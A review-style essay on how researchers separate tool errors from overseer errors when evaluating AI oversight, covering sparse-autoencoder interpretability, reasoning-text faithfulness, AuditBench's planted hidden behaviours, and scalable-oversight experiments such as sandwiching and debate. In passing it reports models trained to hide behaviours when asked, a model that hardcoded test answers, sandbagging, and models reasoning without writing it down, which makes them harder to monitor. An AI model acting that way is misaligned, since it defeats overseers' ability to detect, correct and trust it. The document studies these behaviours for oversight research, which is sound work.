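*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and recommends treating each description of a feature as a hypothesis. Researchers can use new passages, including near misses, to test a claim about when a feature activates. To show that the model relies on the feature, they need to change the feature and see what happens, and even that can mislead. In one case from the review, an edit to a model's activations changed its answer through a pathway that had been dormant before the edit, so the effect did not show how the model normally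 reached the answer.

Descriptions can also be accurate but too vague. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalysed 722 features that people had labelled and found that 82.1% shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features. Scorers that only check whether a label predicts when its feature activates do not penalise shared labels. Someone who reads "plural nouns" and concludes that the feature is the only place where the model handles plurals has made an interpretive error, though a more specific label might have prevented it.

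Combining several tests can help distinguish a bad description from a bad feature. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) gives the example of a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is described as "belt". New passages written to fit the description did not reliably activate the feature, yet the natural passages that activated it most did fit the description. A narrower description would probably fix this. Another feature responded strongly to the word "each" but also to many unrelated words, and rewriting its description would help much less. But language models write and rate the passages in these tests, so their mistakes can affect the diagnosis.

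### Blaming the feature or the description

Kim and colleagues built DECODE, a system in which people make this diagnosis. For each of the 16,384 features, they gathered 20 activating passages, descriptions from three language models, and three scores for each description. An expert uses this evidence to put each feature into one of five categories.

| Category | What the expert finds | What is at fault |
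|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | The descriptions match the passages | Nothing |
| Missed syntax | The descriptions omit a shared word form or spelling | Description |
| Missed context | The descriptions omit a shared topic or tone | Description |
| Noisy activation | The passages have no coherent pattern | Feature |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | Feature |

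The experts begin with pairs of similar features, because they can't detect an arbitrary split by looking at one feature at a time. In one pair, a feature activated on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. The descriptions of both features were accurate. Next, the experts judge whether the descriptions of each remaining feature match its passages. If the passages share a pattern that the descriptions omit, the experts attribute the mismatch to the descriptions. They attribute it to the feature if they see no pattern and the three descriptions have little in common.

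Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours on this. They gave a final category to between 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier trained on their decisions labelled the rest. The table shows the totals, with the number labelled by hand in brackets.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | 8,403 (41) | 7,567 (40) | 7,319 (61) |
| Missed syntax | 70 (3) | 1,187 (6) | 820 (4) |
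| Missed context | 731 (2) | 243 (3) | 590 (2) |
| Noisy activation | 7,123 (16) | 7,369 (20) | 7,613 (25) |
| Incoherent splitting | 57 (26) | 18 (16) | 42 (14) |

Noisy features made up 84% to 89% of the failures. Kim and colleagues conclude that retraining the SAE would address most of the problem, but better instructions for the explainers would not.

Each expert's count of over 7,000 noisy features is an extrapolation from 25 or fewer, so the totals are less precise than they look. To check the labels, one of the researchers spent about eight hours categorising the 233 features that at least one expert had labelled by hand, consulting a language model's reasons while doing so. Kim and colleagues then scored the experts' and classifiers' labels against the researcher's using macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights rare and common categories equally. The experts' labels scored 0.60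 to 0.65, but the classifiers' labels scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The classifiers may have done better on the other features, since DECODE deliberately directs experts to ambiguous ones.

The experts caught faults that the automatic scores missed. Rules based only on the scores found 10% of the noisy features in the reference set and classed 58% as well-explained. Each expert's labels, including those from the classifier, found between 67% and 87% of the noisy features, but only 55% to 75% of the well-explained ones, compared with 84% for the rules. The experts disagreed mainly about how strict to be in separating "well-explained" from "noisy" features, so the true number of noisy features could be considerably lower.

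Bad features and bad descriptions are both tool errors, because both arise before an overseer reads the description. DECODE therefore helps locate faults within the tool, but it does not measure how often people misread the tool's output. It also depends on the experts' own reading, because an expert calls a feature "noisy" after failing to find a pattern and may have missed one. Expert 3 said that patterns in spelling or word form were easier to overlook than patterns in meaning. If the explainers miss the same pattern, their descriptions are likely to disagree, which makes the feature look even noisier. The expert's interpretive error would then appear in the results as a fault in the SAE, and the researchers might retrain the SAE when they needed a better description.

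Agreement among explainers is an equally imperfect guide, because language models can share blind spots. This agreement can also influence the experts. Expert 2 read a summary of what the explainers agreed on before reading the passages. For one feature, the summary was the word "missing". The expert searched the passages for that idea, found few matches and rejected the explainers' descriptions, but accepted them after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". Kim and colleagues treat this as anchoring, meaning that the summary influenced the expert's judgement too much. The summary could also have helped the expert see a real pattern.

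Testing predictions on new text would be a more independent check. Expert 3 wanted to type in sentences and see whether they activated the feature, which DECODE does not allow. If an expert thinks a feature responds to omissions, they could write sentences with and without omissions and compare the activations. Correct predictions would support the expert's description of when the feature activates, but not a claim about how the model uses it.

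### Reasoning text that misleads and reasoning text that people misread

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text may misstate how the model reached its answer, even though reading it seems easier than interpreting the model's internals. For example, a model might adopt an answer the user suggested but write out a calculation that never mentions the suggestion. If the text is supposed to report how the model reached the answer, this is a tool error, and even a careful reader may have no way to detect it. If the text is faithful but the reader thinks a passing remark was decisive, that is an interpretive error.

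Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier step in a reasoning text a later step depended on. They had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve simple school math problems. They deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its meaning changed, they counted the later sentence as dependent on the deleted one. The models always produced the most probable next word, so random variation could not explain the change.

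Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions about which one of four earlier sentences in a model's reasoning had affected a later sentence. For each question, they saw the problem, the reasoning so far and how the later sentence would begin without the sentence that affected it. On average they chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. Spending longer on a question did not help, and neither did a background in science or experience with AI.

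One question shows why the task was so hard. In the problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option restates these figures, but the correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model starts working out what to find first. It can still get the distance from the problem itself if the restated figures are removed.

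The experiment therefore measured which sentence the model could not do without, not which facts it used. If a fact appears twice, deleting one copy may change nothing, even if the model normally relies on that copy. Lamsiyah and colleagues make the same point about SAE features, which can seem unimportant when a model has another way to get the same result. Someone who chose the restated figures might have been marked wrong despite correctly identifying where the fact appeared.

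It is also unclear whether the participants misread the text or the text gave them too little information, because nobody calculated how well an ideal user could have done with the same sentences. If the wording suggests one dependency and the model has another, the text is a misleading account of the process. The same participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% on Qwen3-32B's, so the difference must come from the texts or from the particular questions, of which there were only about 25 per model. Letting people practise on hundreds of examples with feedback would help distinguish misreading from missing information. If they became much more accurate, the text must have contained usable clues that the original participants did not recognise.

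Agreement among participants also did not reliably indicate a correct answer. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right on only 40% of those questions.

Reading a model's reasoning can still be useful for oversight despite these results. A reader who sees a plan to delete a file may not need to know which sentence prompted it. But the experiment suggests that people should be wary of using the text to reconstruct why a model did something, at least without checking what happens when they remove a step. Models also do some reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that they increasingly solve hard problems this way, and 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra solving problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes,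 up from about six minutes for earlier models.

### Planting a behaviour for an investigator to find

Researchers can get around the lack of a reference standard by training a model to behave in a particular way and testing whether an investigator discovers the behaviour, much as medical researchers plant wrong suggestions. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. They also trained the models not to disclose their behaviour when asked.

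The investigator in these tests was an AI, Claude Haiku 4.5, not a person. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another AI counted the investigation as a success if at least one was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Three ways of prompting the model outside a normal chat | 34.5–35.0% |
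| The same three, with automatic batches of prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Summaries of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three prompting tools let the investigator write the start of the model's reply, have the model write the user's message, or have it continue plain text. They were no better than chat when the investigator used them directly, but they became the best tools in the experiment when a separate program generated 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results. That program also used Claude Haiku 4.5, so the improvement did not require a more capable model. The investigator had been getting too little out of a useful technique.

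Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave little benefit overall, but they helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator discovered this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with an SAE. The active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools' outputs separately from the investigation. They gave an AI the true answer and had it judge whether the outputs contained strong evidence of the behaviour. They also asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to guess the behaviour from a collection of outputs alone. Some tools that did well on such tests did not help in a full investigation. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

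One is that the investigator often did not use a tool it had. In two-thirds of the attempts where it could ask the model to continue plain text, it never did. Like the programmers who never tested a refund, it therefore lacked the evidence it needed to interpret.

Tools can also distract the investigator. In attempts where it read the summaries of earlier conversations, it questioned the model only about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of those attempts it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. This looks like over-reliance on the tool. The honesty tool, by contrast, often made models admit to faults they did not have. Those false admissions were tool errors, and even a more careful investigator might have wasted time on them.

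The remaining cause is misinterpretation. One model became steadily more excitable as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy, a tendency to please the user. This is the clearest interpretive error of the three because the investigator had read correct evidence. Another case is less clear. A model cheated on coding tests by writing in the expected answers, and an SAE found features in it related to the input and output formats of programming problems. The investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. The features were relevant, but someone who didn't already know the answer might reasonably have missed their significance.

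The success rates also overstate the investigator's ability in one respect, because it could make nine false accusations out of ten and still succeed, whereas a real overseer would have to work out which one was true. How useful a tool seemed also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Having the model continue plain text, with automatic batches of prompts, led to success in over 80% of attempts when the researchers had trained the model on documents describing the behaviour. When they had trained it on example conversations and used the stronger method of discouraging disclosure, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. Undesirable behaviour that arises by accident in ordinary training might be harder to find than behaviour planted in either way.

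AuditBench gives no direct evidence about how well people would use the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues mention two earlier tests with human investigators. In one, three of four teams discovered that a model secretly aimed to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. In the other, studying the models' inputs and outputs was not enough to identify those that were deliberately underperforming. A team's success or failure does not show whether it had the right evidence, and once people know the answer they cannot investigate the same model again with a different tool. Researchers could instead show saved outputs to new readers. If most readers of the excitable model's summaries named its behaviour correctly, the AI investigator's mistake would be weak evidence about human overseers. If most also called it sycophancy, clearer summaries might help both people and AI investigators.

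## Human raters and judges in scalable oversight experiments

Showing saved outputs to new readers is useful only if someone knows the right answer. This is a particular problem for research on scalable oversight, which studies methods intended to let people judge AI work they couldn't reliably judge on their own. Researchers therefore mostly test these methods on questions that experts can answer but the participants can't.

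### A model between laypeople and experts

Ajeya Cotra proposed a version of this design, called sandwiching, in 2021. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Ordinary people then try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and the experts only score the result.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a small version with answer keys instead of experts. Participants chatted with an AI assistant while answering four-choice questions from two sets, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU contains exam questions, many on specialised subjects. QuALITY tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes per question.

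| Share of answers right | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model scored about 10 points higher than the model's best score, but the scores do not show what they contributed. Suppose a participant knows 43% of the MMLU answers and guesses the rest, and so scores 57% alone. If they keep the answers they know and copy the model on the others, and the model is right on 57% of those, they will score about 76%. That is almost exactly what the participants scored, and it requires no ability to detect the model's errors.

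The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, about five points too low, so participants probably did something more there. Some reported asking the model for quotations and checking them against the story. Both estimates would be lower if the model did worse on the questions that people could not answer.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found some support for this explanation when they reanalysed the data. On MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. The gap was larger in a replication and absent on QuALITY. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered MMLU questions themselves when they could and otherwise deferred to the model. But the conversations may have been longer because the questions were harder.

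Participants with the model still got about a quarter of the MMLU questions wrong, and the scores do not distinguish errors caused by false statements they could not check from mistakes they could have noticed. Bowman and colleagues report that participants sometimes accepted confident false claims because they knew little about the subject. When the researchers combined the participants' answers, the group had the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions but was wrong on about 16 of those.

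Two design choices limit how far the results apply to real oversight. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which an overseer of a more capable system could not see. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one of the five participants on each task, because the two scored 84% and 89% unaided and so did not need the model's knowledge. Excluding them kept the model between the laypeople and the experts in ability, but also made it harder to observe cases where the model's help was useless.

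### Sending uncertain cases to people

People can judge only the cases where a model is unsure, instead of consulting it on every question. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini chatbot. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate. The reference standard was the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers.

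The AI rater searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and judged the sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common judgement. They measured its confidence as the share of the remaining runs that gave that judgement. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for majority votes among them.

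However, on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while people's majority votes were right 71.3% of the time. Using people's votes for those sentences and the AI's judgements for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

They then tested whether the AI could still help people with these 280 sentences, even though it was less accurate than they were. Different groups, averaging about 72 people, saw different parts of its output. In the table below, "evidence" means quotations the AI selected from web pages. People who saw the evidence always saw the search results too. The last two columns split the sentences by whether the AI's overall judgement was right, even for people who did not see that judgement.

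| What people saw | Accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence and reasoning | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Judgement | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Judgement and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
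| Evidence, reasoning and judgement | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, judgement and confidence | No clear change | 84% | Worse |
| Two opposing outputs (debate) | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The figure of about 45% follows from the other numbers in its row. Evidence was the only form of assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy. It improved accuracy when the AI was right and did not detectably reduce it when the AI was wrong.

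Comparing the evidence group, which saw the AI's quotations, with the group that also saw its reasoning and judgement comes close to a substitution test. On sentences that the AI misjudged, people were right 64% of the time in the first group and about 45% in the second. So in roughly a fifth of these cases, similar people could reach the right verdict from the evidence, but the AI's conclusions led them to the wrong one. Evidence raised people's sensitivity (d′ in signal detection theory) from about 0.85 to 1.2. Adding the reasoning and judgement lowered it to about 0.95 and made people more inclined to agree with the AI.

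Some of this deference may have been reasonable, because the instructions warned people that the AI could be wrong but not that it was less accurate than they were on these sentences. People who saw the AI's confidence, which was low on all 280 sentences, had a better warning but still relied on the AI too much. Offering a bonus for accuracy did not stop over-reliance either.

Jain and colleagues point out a flaw in their measure of over-reliance, which counts the AI as wrong whenever its final judgement was wrong, even if its evidence was sound. Someone who appeared to resist a wrong AI may therefore have been following a correct quotation that the AI had misread. In such cases, the AI's error was in its final judgement, and hiding that judgement is a reasonable fix.

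In a further round, majority votes by people given evidence were correct for 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of this improvement, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. When practised people later worked without assistance, combining their votes with the AI's judgements gave an accuracy of 90.3%. By then, evidence no longer helped, and showing people the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. The benefit of a tool therefore depends on the skill of the people using it, and a benefit seen with beginners may disappear as they gain practice.

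### Judging an answer that is usually right

In both of their own experiments at Modulo Research, Recchia and colleagues told participants that a model was usually, but not always, right. In one experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, talked to GPT-3.5 and answered again. The researchers chose each person's questions so that GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of the four correctly when asked directly beforehand.

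Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it. Copying the model's original answers would have given 75%. These figures imply that participants ended up wrong on about 100 of the 576 questions the model had originally answered correctly and on 120 of the 192 it had answered wrongly.

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which participants chose the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation, so the participants had no wrong answer to reject. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from what it said, or both. The other 12 included accidental choices and conversations that produced nothing useful. Researchers who recorded only the model's original answer would have overestimated how often people caught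 its errors.

Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This did not significantly improve their accuracy overall (73% against 69%), but they moved less towards the model's original answer and were right more often when that answer was wrong. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) similarly found that AI judges agreed less often with a model's chosen answer when another model argued against it.

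In the other experiment, people could check the AI's answers by searching the web. Over several weeks, 106 UK freelancers each answered 48 questions, reading GPT-4's answer to each and then searching for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to research, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert, so good guidance might still help people.

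After researching the questions, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. As an ideal user gathers informative evidence, their confidence in a wrong answer should fall on average, so the rise suggests that participants searched for or weighed evidence badly. But GPT-4 was wrong on only about 12 questions, and the web may have been misleading on those. Participants may also have given GPT-4's answers too little weight at first and corrected this later.

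Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI output, and were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers. A group of ten is too small for a precise comparison, but those two scores suggest that a skilled person could have answered most of the questions by searching the web. To test for confirmation bias more directly, researchers could take the questions that GPT-4 got wrong and have a larger group research them without seeing its answers. If this group were right much more often than the people who saw the answers, the answers would probably be the cause.

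### Knowing where the error is

A judge can reject a flawed solution without finding the flaw, and researchers can detect this only if they know where the error is. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets of long solutions and arguments in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with some legal questions. Experts checked the material and marked or described the specific errors in most of it.

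Suppose experts have marked step 4 of a solution as wrong, and a judge reads the solution along with an AI critic's review of it. If the critic did not mention step 4 and the judge accepted the solution, the critic made a tool error, although the judge might still have spotted the mistake unaided. If the critic explained what was wrong with step 4 and the judge still accepted the solution, the judge had the evidence but did not use it properly. If the critic instead objected to step 6, which was sound, and the judge rejected the solution for that reason, a yes-or-no score would count the verdict as a success even though neither of them found the flaw.

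Recchia and colleagues used the datasets mainly to test AI models as critics, but they also measured how well human experts did.

| Material | Flawed items recognised as flawed | Flawed items where experts named the marked error |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments about whether code works | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Sentences in legal arguments | 81.6% | 58.7% |
| Sentences in Lojban arguments | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Sentences in surgical arguments | 89.7% | 84.6% |
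| AI answers to hard medical exam questions | 44.4% | 34.4% |

For code and law, experts often recognised that something was wrong but did not name the marked error. They did worst on arguments that reached the right conclusion about a piece of code through faulty reasoning, naming the marked error only 26.4% of the time. An overseer who relies on whether the conclusion looks right would probably miss such errors.

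Some of these apparent failures may not be real, because an AI decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error and would have marked an expert wrong for naming a different but genuine flaw. Blaming a missed error on the critic or the judge is also only as reliable as the experts' marks, and experts disagree. In the medical dataset, two clinicians checked each of 319 questions, and in 97 cases neither chose the official answer. Recchia and colleagues excluded those questions from their tests.

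### Two AIs arguing before a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than making one convincing, so that honest arguments would tend to win. If so, developers could make AIs more honest by training them to win debates.

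Researchers have usually compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer that is wrong half of the time. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, consider this a weak comparison, because a judge who hears both sides should do better than one who half of the time hears only the wrong side. They also object to measuring success by the judge's accuracy. If an AI is honest more than 90% of the time, a judge who believes everything it says will be right more than 90% of the time without providing any oversight.

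They propose measuring how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth:

agent score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and p_false is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after an AI has argued for that. The two can add up to more than 1 because they come from separate conversations. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives a probability of 1 both times, so the difference is zero and the AI gains nothing by being honest.

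When two equally able AIs debate simultaneously, the judge scores both answers on the same arguments, so the two probabilities must add up to 1. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8, the false one must get 0.2, and the difference between their natural logs is about 1.39.

The measure shows whether a method rewards honesty, but not why a method fails to do so. A p_false of 0.6 might mean that the judge was credulous or that the false argument had no detectable weakness. To find out which, researchers could show the same arguments to a better judge.

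Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested the measure on 100 school maths questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Debate had the highest score difference. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone, perhaps because talking to the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. But an AI judge may not make the same errors as a person. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report such a difference in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

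*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate and consultancy with human judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and assessed factual claims about it. Judges were more accurate after debates, whichever views they held. In consultancies, they were right 62.8% of the time when the consultant argued for their initial view and 58.7% when it argued against it. Among judges with mainstream views, accuracy fell further, from 65.5% to 52.6%.

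Debate's advantage probably came partly from better information, because a consultant arguing for a false claim has no opponent to point out the flaw. The errors that remained after debates are harder to attribute. The honest debater may have failed to mention the decisive evidence, or may have presented it clearly to a judge who dismissed it.

Experts could mark the decisive flaw in each false claim and check whether the honest debater exposed it. If the flaw never came up, better debaters would be the most obvious remedy. If it did, showing the transcript to new judges would help determine whether the original judge misread it or the debater explained the flaw poorly. Judges' prior views complicate this test, because two people who started with different evidence can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same transcript.

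Jain and colleagues' debate condition shows how debaters and judges can fail together. The AI had not been trained to argue both sides, and its two outputs were together twice as long as the next longest form of assistance. People were about as accurate with the debate as without assistance, whether the AI's main judgement was right or wrong. They may have found the arguments uninformative or stopped reading them. Shorter debates between trained debaters could help separate these explanations.

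It is also unclear whether debate is better than asking a capable model for its own answer. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using an oversight method did better than people who saw one modern model argue for the answer it preferred.

### Allowing for human errors in unknown places

Even perfect debaters could lead to a false conclusion if their human judges make systematic errors. In a comment, Irving separates two ways debate could fail. One can think of a debate as a shortcut through an enormous computation that consults people at many points. People's biases could make the full computation unsafe, in which case debate can't be expected to fix it. Even if the full computation would be safe, training might fail to produce debaters who follow it faithfully. Irving gives the example of researchers who use AI to develop safety methods and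 are too optimistic about whether new ones will work.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considers how a debate could tolerate some human errors without anyone knowing where they are. Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions. In the debate, Alice tries to show that a statement is true and Bob tries to show that it is false. Bob may choose any set of up to a fraction ε of all questions and replace people's answers to them with anything he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only if her argument would still hold despite errors on any such set.

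Suppose ε is 1%, so Bob can overturn 1% of the human answers. If Alice's argument depends on one answer, Bob can overturn it and win. She needs support from so many different questions that Bob cannot overturn enough of the answers to defeat her argument. Bob does not have to prove that people were wrong about any particular question, which is useful when nobody can check.

Bob's set could be too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it, for each question, whether to reject the human answer. The copy starts fresh for each question, so its earlier answers cannot influence later ones. Researchers can test it on a sample of questions to check that it does not reject too many answers. Irving acknowledges that the copy would need to work out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard.

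A more basic difficulty is that the 1% error rate depends on which questions people are asked. Suppose people answer 10,000 ordinary questions and get 100 wrong. Debaters trained to win could learn to ask about the topics that confuse people. If they take half of their questions from those 100 and half from the other 9,900, people will be wrong 50% of the time, even though a test on ordinary questions would still show a 1% error rate.

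*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a similar risk when AI agents do safety research, because training pressure can leave mostly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Researchers can observe the questions that trained debaters ask, so they could instead measure human error on those. But they would still be assuming that people get few of those questions wrong, which would be much harder to justify.

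The researcher Wei Dai objected in a comment that nobody can measure ε on questions without known answers, which are the questions people most need help with. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes produce better answers to compare with the originals. This comparison would give some idea of ε if researchers also knew which mix of questions to sample, but it would miss any errors that the larger team shared.

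Irving's other suggestion was to raise ε until the debates stop making useful progress on the task, then lower it slightly. He conceded that this "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate the method can tolerate and still be useful, which could be far below people's actual error rate.

Wei Dai also doubted that many arguments could survive Bob's objections. If a debate is about whether a particular program ever stops running, the questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs. Bob could overturn the answers to all of them and stay within his limit. Alice would then win only if she could prove her case without any of those answers.

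Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, argued that a single fraction is too simple to describe human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or facing questions too hard for them, and many of those mistakes are close to random. People being manipulated may instead err in a predictable direction. An estimate of ε from rested people answering neutral questions could therefore be much too low for the same people judging a persuasive debater.

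## What each experimental design can and cannot attribute

The design of an experiment determines how much of the error researchers can attribute to the tool and how much to the overseer. The table compares six designs, with an example of each.

| Design | Example | What stays fixed | What researchers can attribute | What they must assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone against the pair | Goh's doctors with GPT-4 | The cases | The gap between the tool's score and the pair's | The tool gives its users the same outputs as it gave in the test alone |
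| Seeded errors | Bernstein's sham AI for chest radiographs | The case, while the output changes | Wrong verdicts that a wrong output caused, given an unaided baseline | Planted errors are as common and as hard to spot as natural ones |
| Judgements before and after seeing the tool | The experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed | The person and the case | Good and bad switches, reliance loss and discrimination loss | Asking for a first judgement does not change how people use the tool |
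| Elicited probabilities | Agarwal's radiologists | The case and the AI's figure | The weight people give to the AI's evidence and to their own | People report what they believe, and the equation for combining evidence is right |
| Step-by-step tracing | Dissanayake's programmers | Nothing, because researchers only observe | The step at which a case went wrong | The records show what people noticed |
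| Expert-marked flaws | Recchia's FindTheFlaws | The location of each flaw | Whether the tool reported the flaw and whether the overseer recognised it | The experts found every flaw and marked no sound step |

The gap between a tool's score alone and the score of a person using it is easy to measure but hard to interpret. For example, the doctors' prompts may explain some of the gap between their score with GPT-4 and GPT-4's score alone. Even when the two scores are equal, the person may have corrected ten of the tool's errors and added ten new ones.

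Tracing gives more detail about individual cases, but it cannot show whether fixing the failed step would have been enough to prevent the error. For example, a programmer who never tested a refund might have misread the result anyway.

Researchers can avoid some of these assumptions by combining designs. Bernstein's radiologists also read the radiographs without AI, which showed how many of their errors they would have made unaided. If experts had marked the lesions and the radiologists had pointed to what they saw, the experiment could also have shown whether those who rejected a wrong label did so for the right reason.

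### When a verdict hides the right answer

A real decision can prevent researchers from learning what the right answer was. If a judge demands cash bail from a defendant, nobody finds out whether that person would have stayed out of trouble if released without it. This is known as the selective labels problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows how to compare decisions made with and without AI despite this problem.

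In an experiment, researchers choose at random which cases come with an AI recommendation. For example, a judge might decide 1,000 randomly chosen cases without recommendations and 1,000 with them. The method also works with records of past decisions if researchers can assume that the cases with and without recommendations are alike after adjusting for recorded differences.

| | Without AI | With AI |
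|---|---|---|
| Released and stayed out of trouble | 500 | 530 |
| Released and reoffended | 100 | 120 |
| Cash bail, so the right answer is unknown | 400 | 350 |

Because assignment was random, about the same number of people in each group would not reoffend if released. With AI recommendations, the judge released 30 more of these people, and so demanded unnecessary bail from 30 fewer. The judge also released 20 more people who reoffended. If both errors are equally bad, the recommendations prevented a net 10 errors, though the total number of errors is unknown.

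Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where an algorithm recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge's decision matched the algorithm's recommendation in 70% of the 943 cases where the judge did not see it and in 76% of the 948 cases where the judge did. The recommendations did not significantly change the judge's error rate.

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for how the algorithm alone would have compared with the judge, because the judge had demanded bail from some of the people it would have released. They still found that the algorithm alone would have done worse, demanding unnecessary bail more often, so the judge would have been wrong to follow it every time. But the comparison does not show how many of the judge's remaining errors an ideal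 user of the recommendations would have avoided.

The method also defines the right decision by what would happen if the judge released the person without bail. Some people might reoffend whatever the judge decided, and accounting for this would require stronger assumptions, as Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge in an earlier version of the paper.

### Shares of blame depend on the order of repair

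Suppose researchers have managed to test every combination of tool and overseer, with these results:

| Verdicts right, out of 100 | Actual overseer | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|
| Actual tool | 70 | 80 |
| Perfect tool | 85 | 100 |

The actual tool and overseer together lose 30 points. If researchers first replace the tool with a perfect one, they recover 15 points, and replacing the overseer recovers the other 15. If they replace the overseer first, they recover 10 points, and replacing the tool recovers the other 20. The tool is therefore responsible for half of the loss in the first order and two-thirds in the second, because a perfect tool helps more when the overseer uses it well.

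One solution is to average over the possible orders. The result is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the gains from cooperation among the players of a game. Here the tool's share is 17.5 points and the overseer's is 12.5. The two shares always add up to the total loss, and neither depends on which part comes first.

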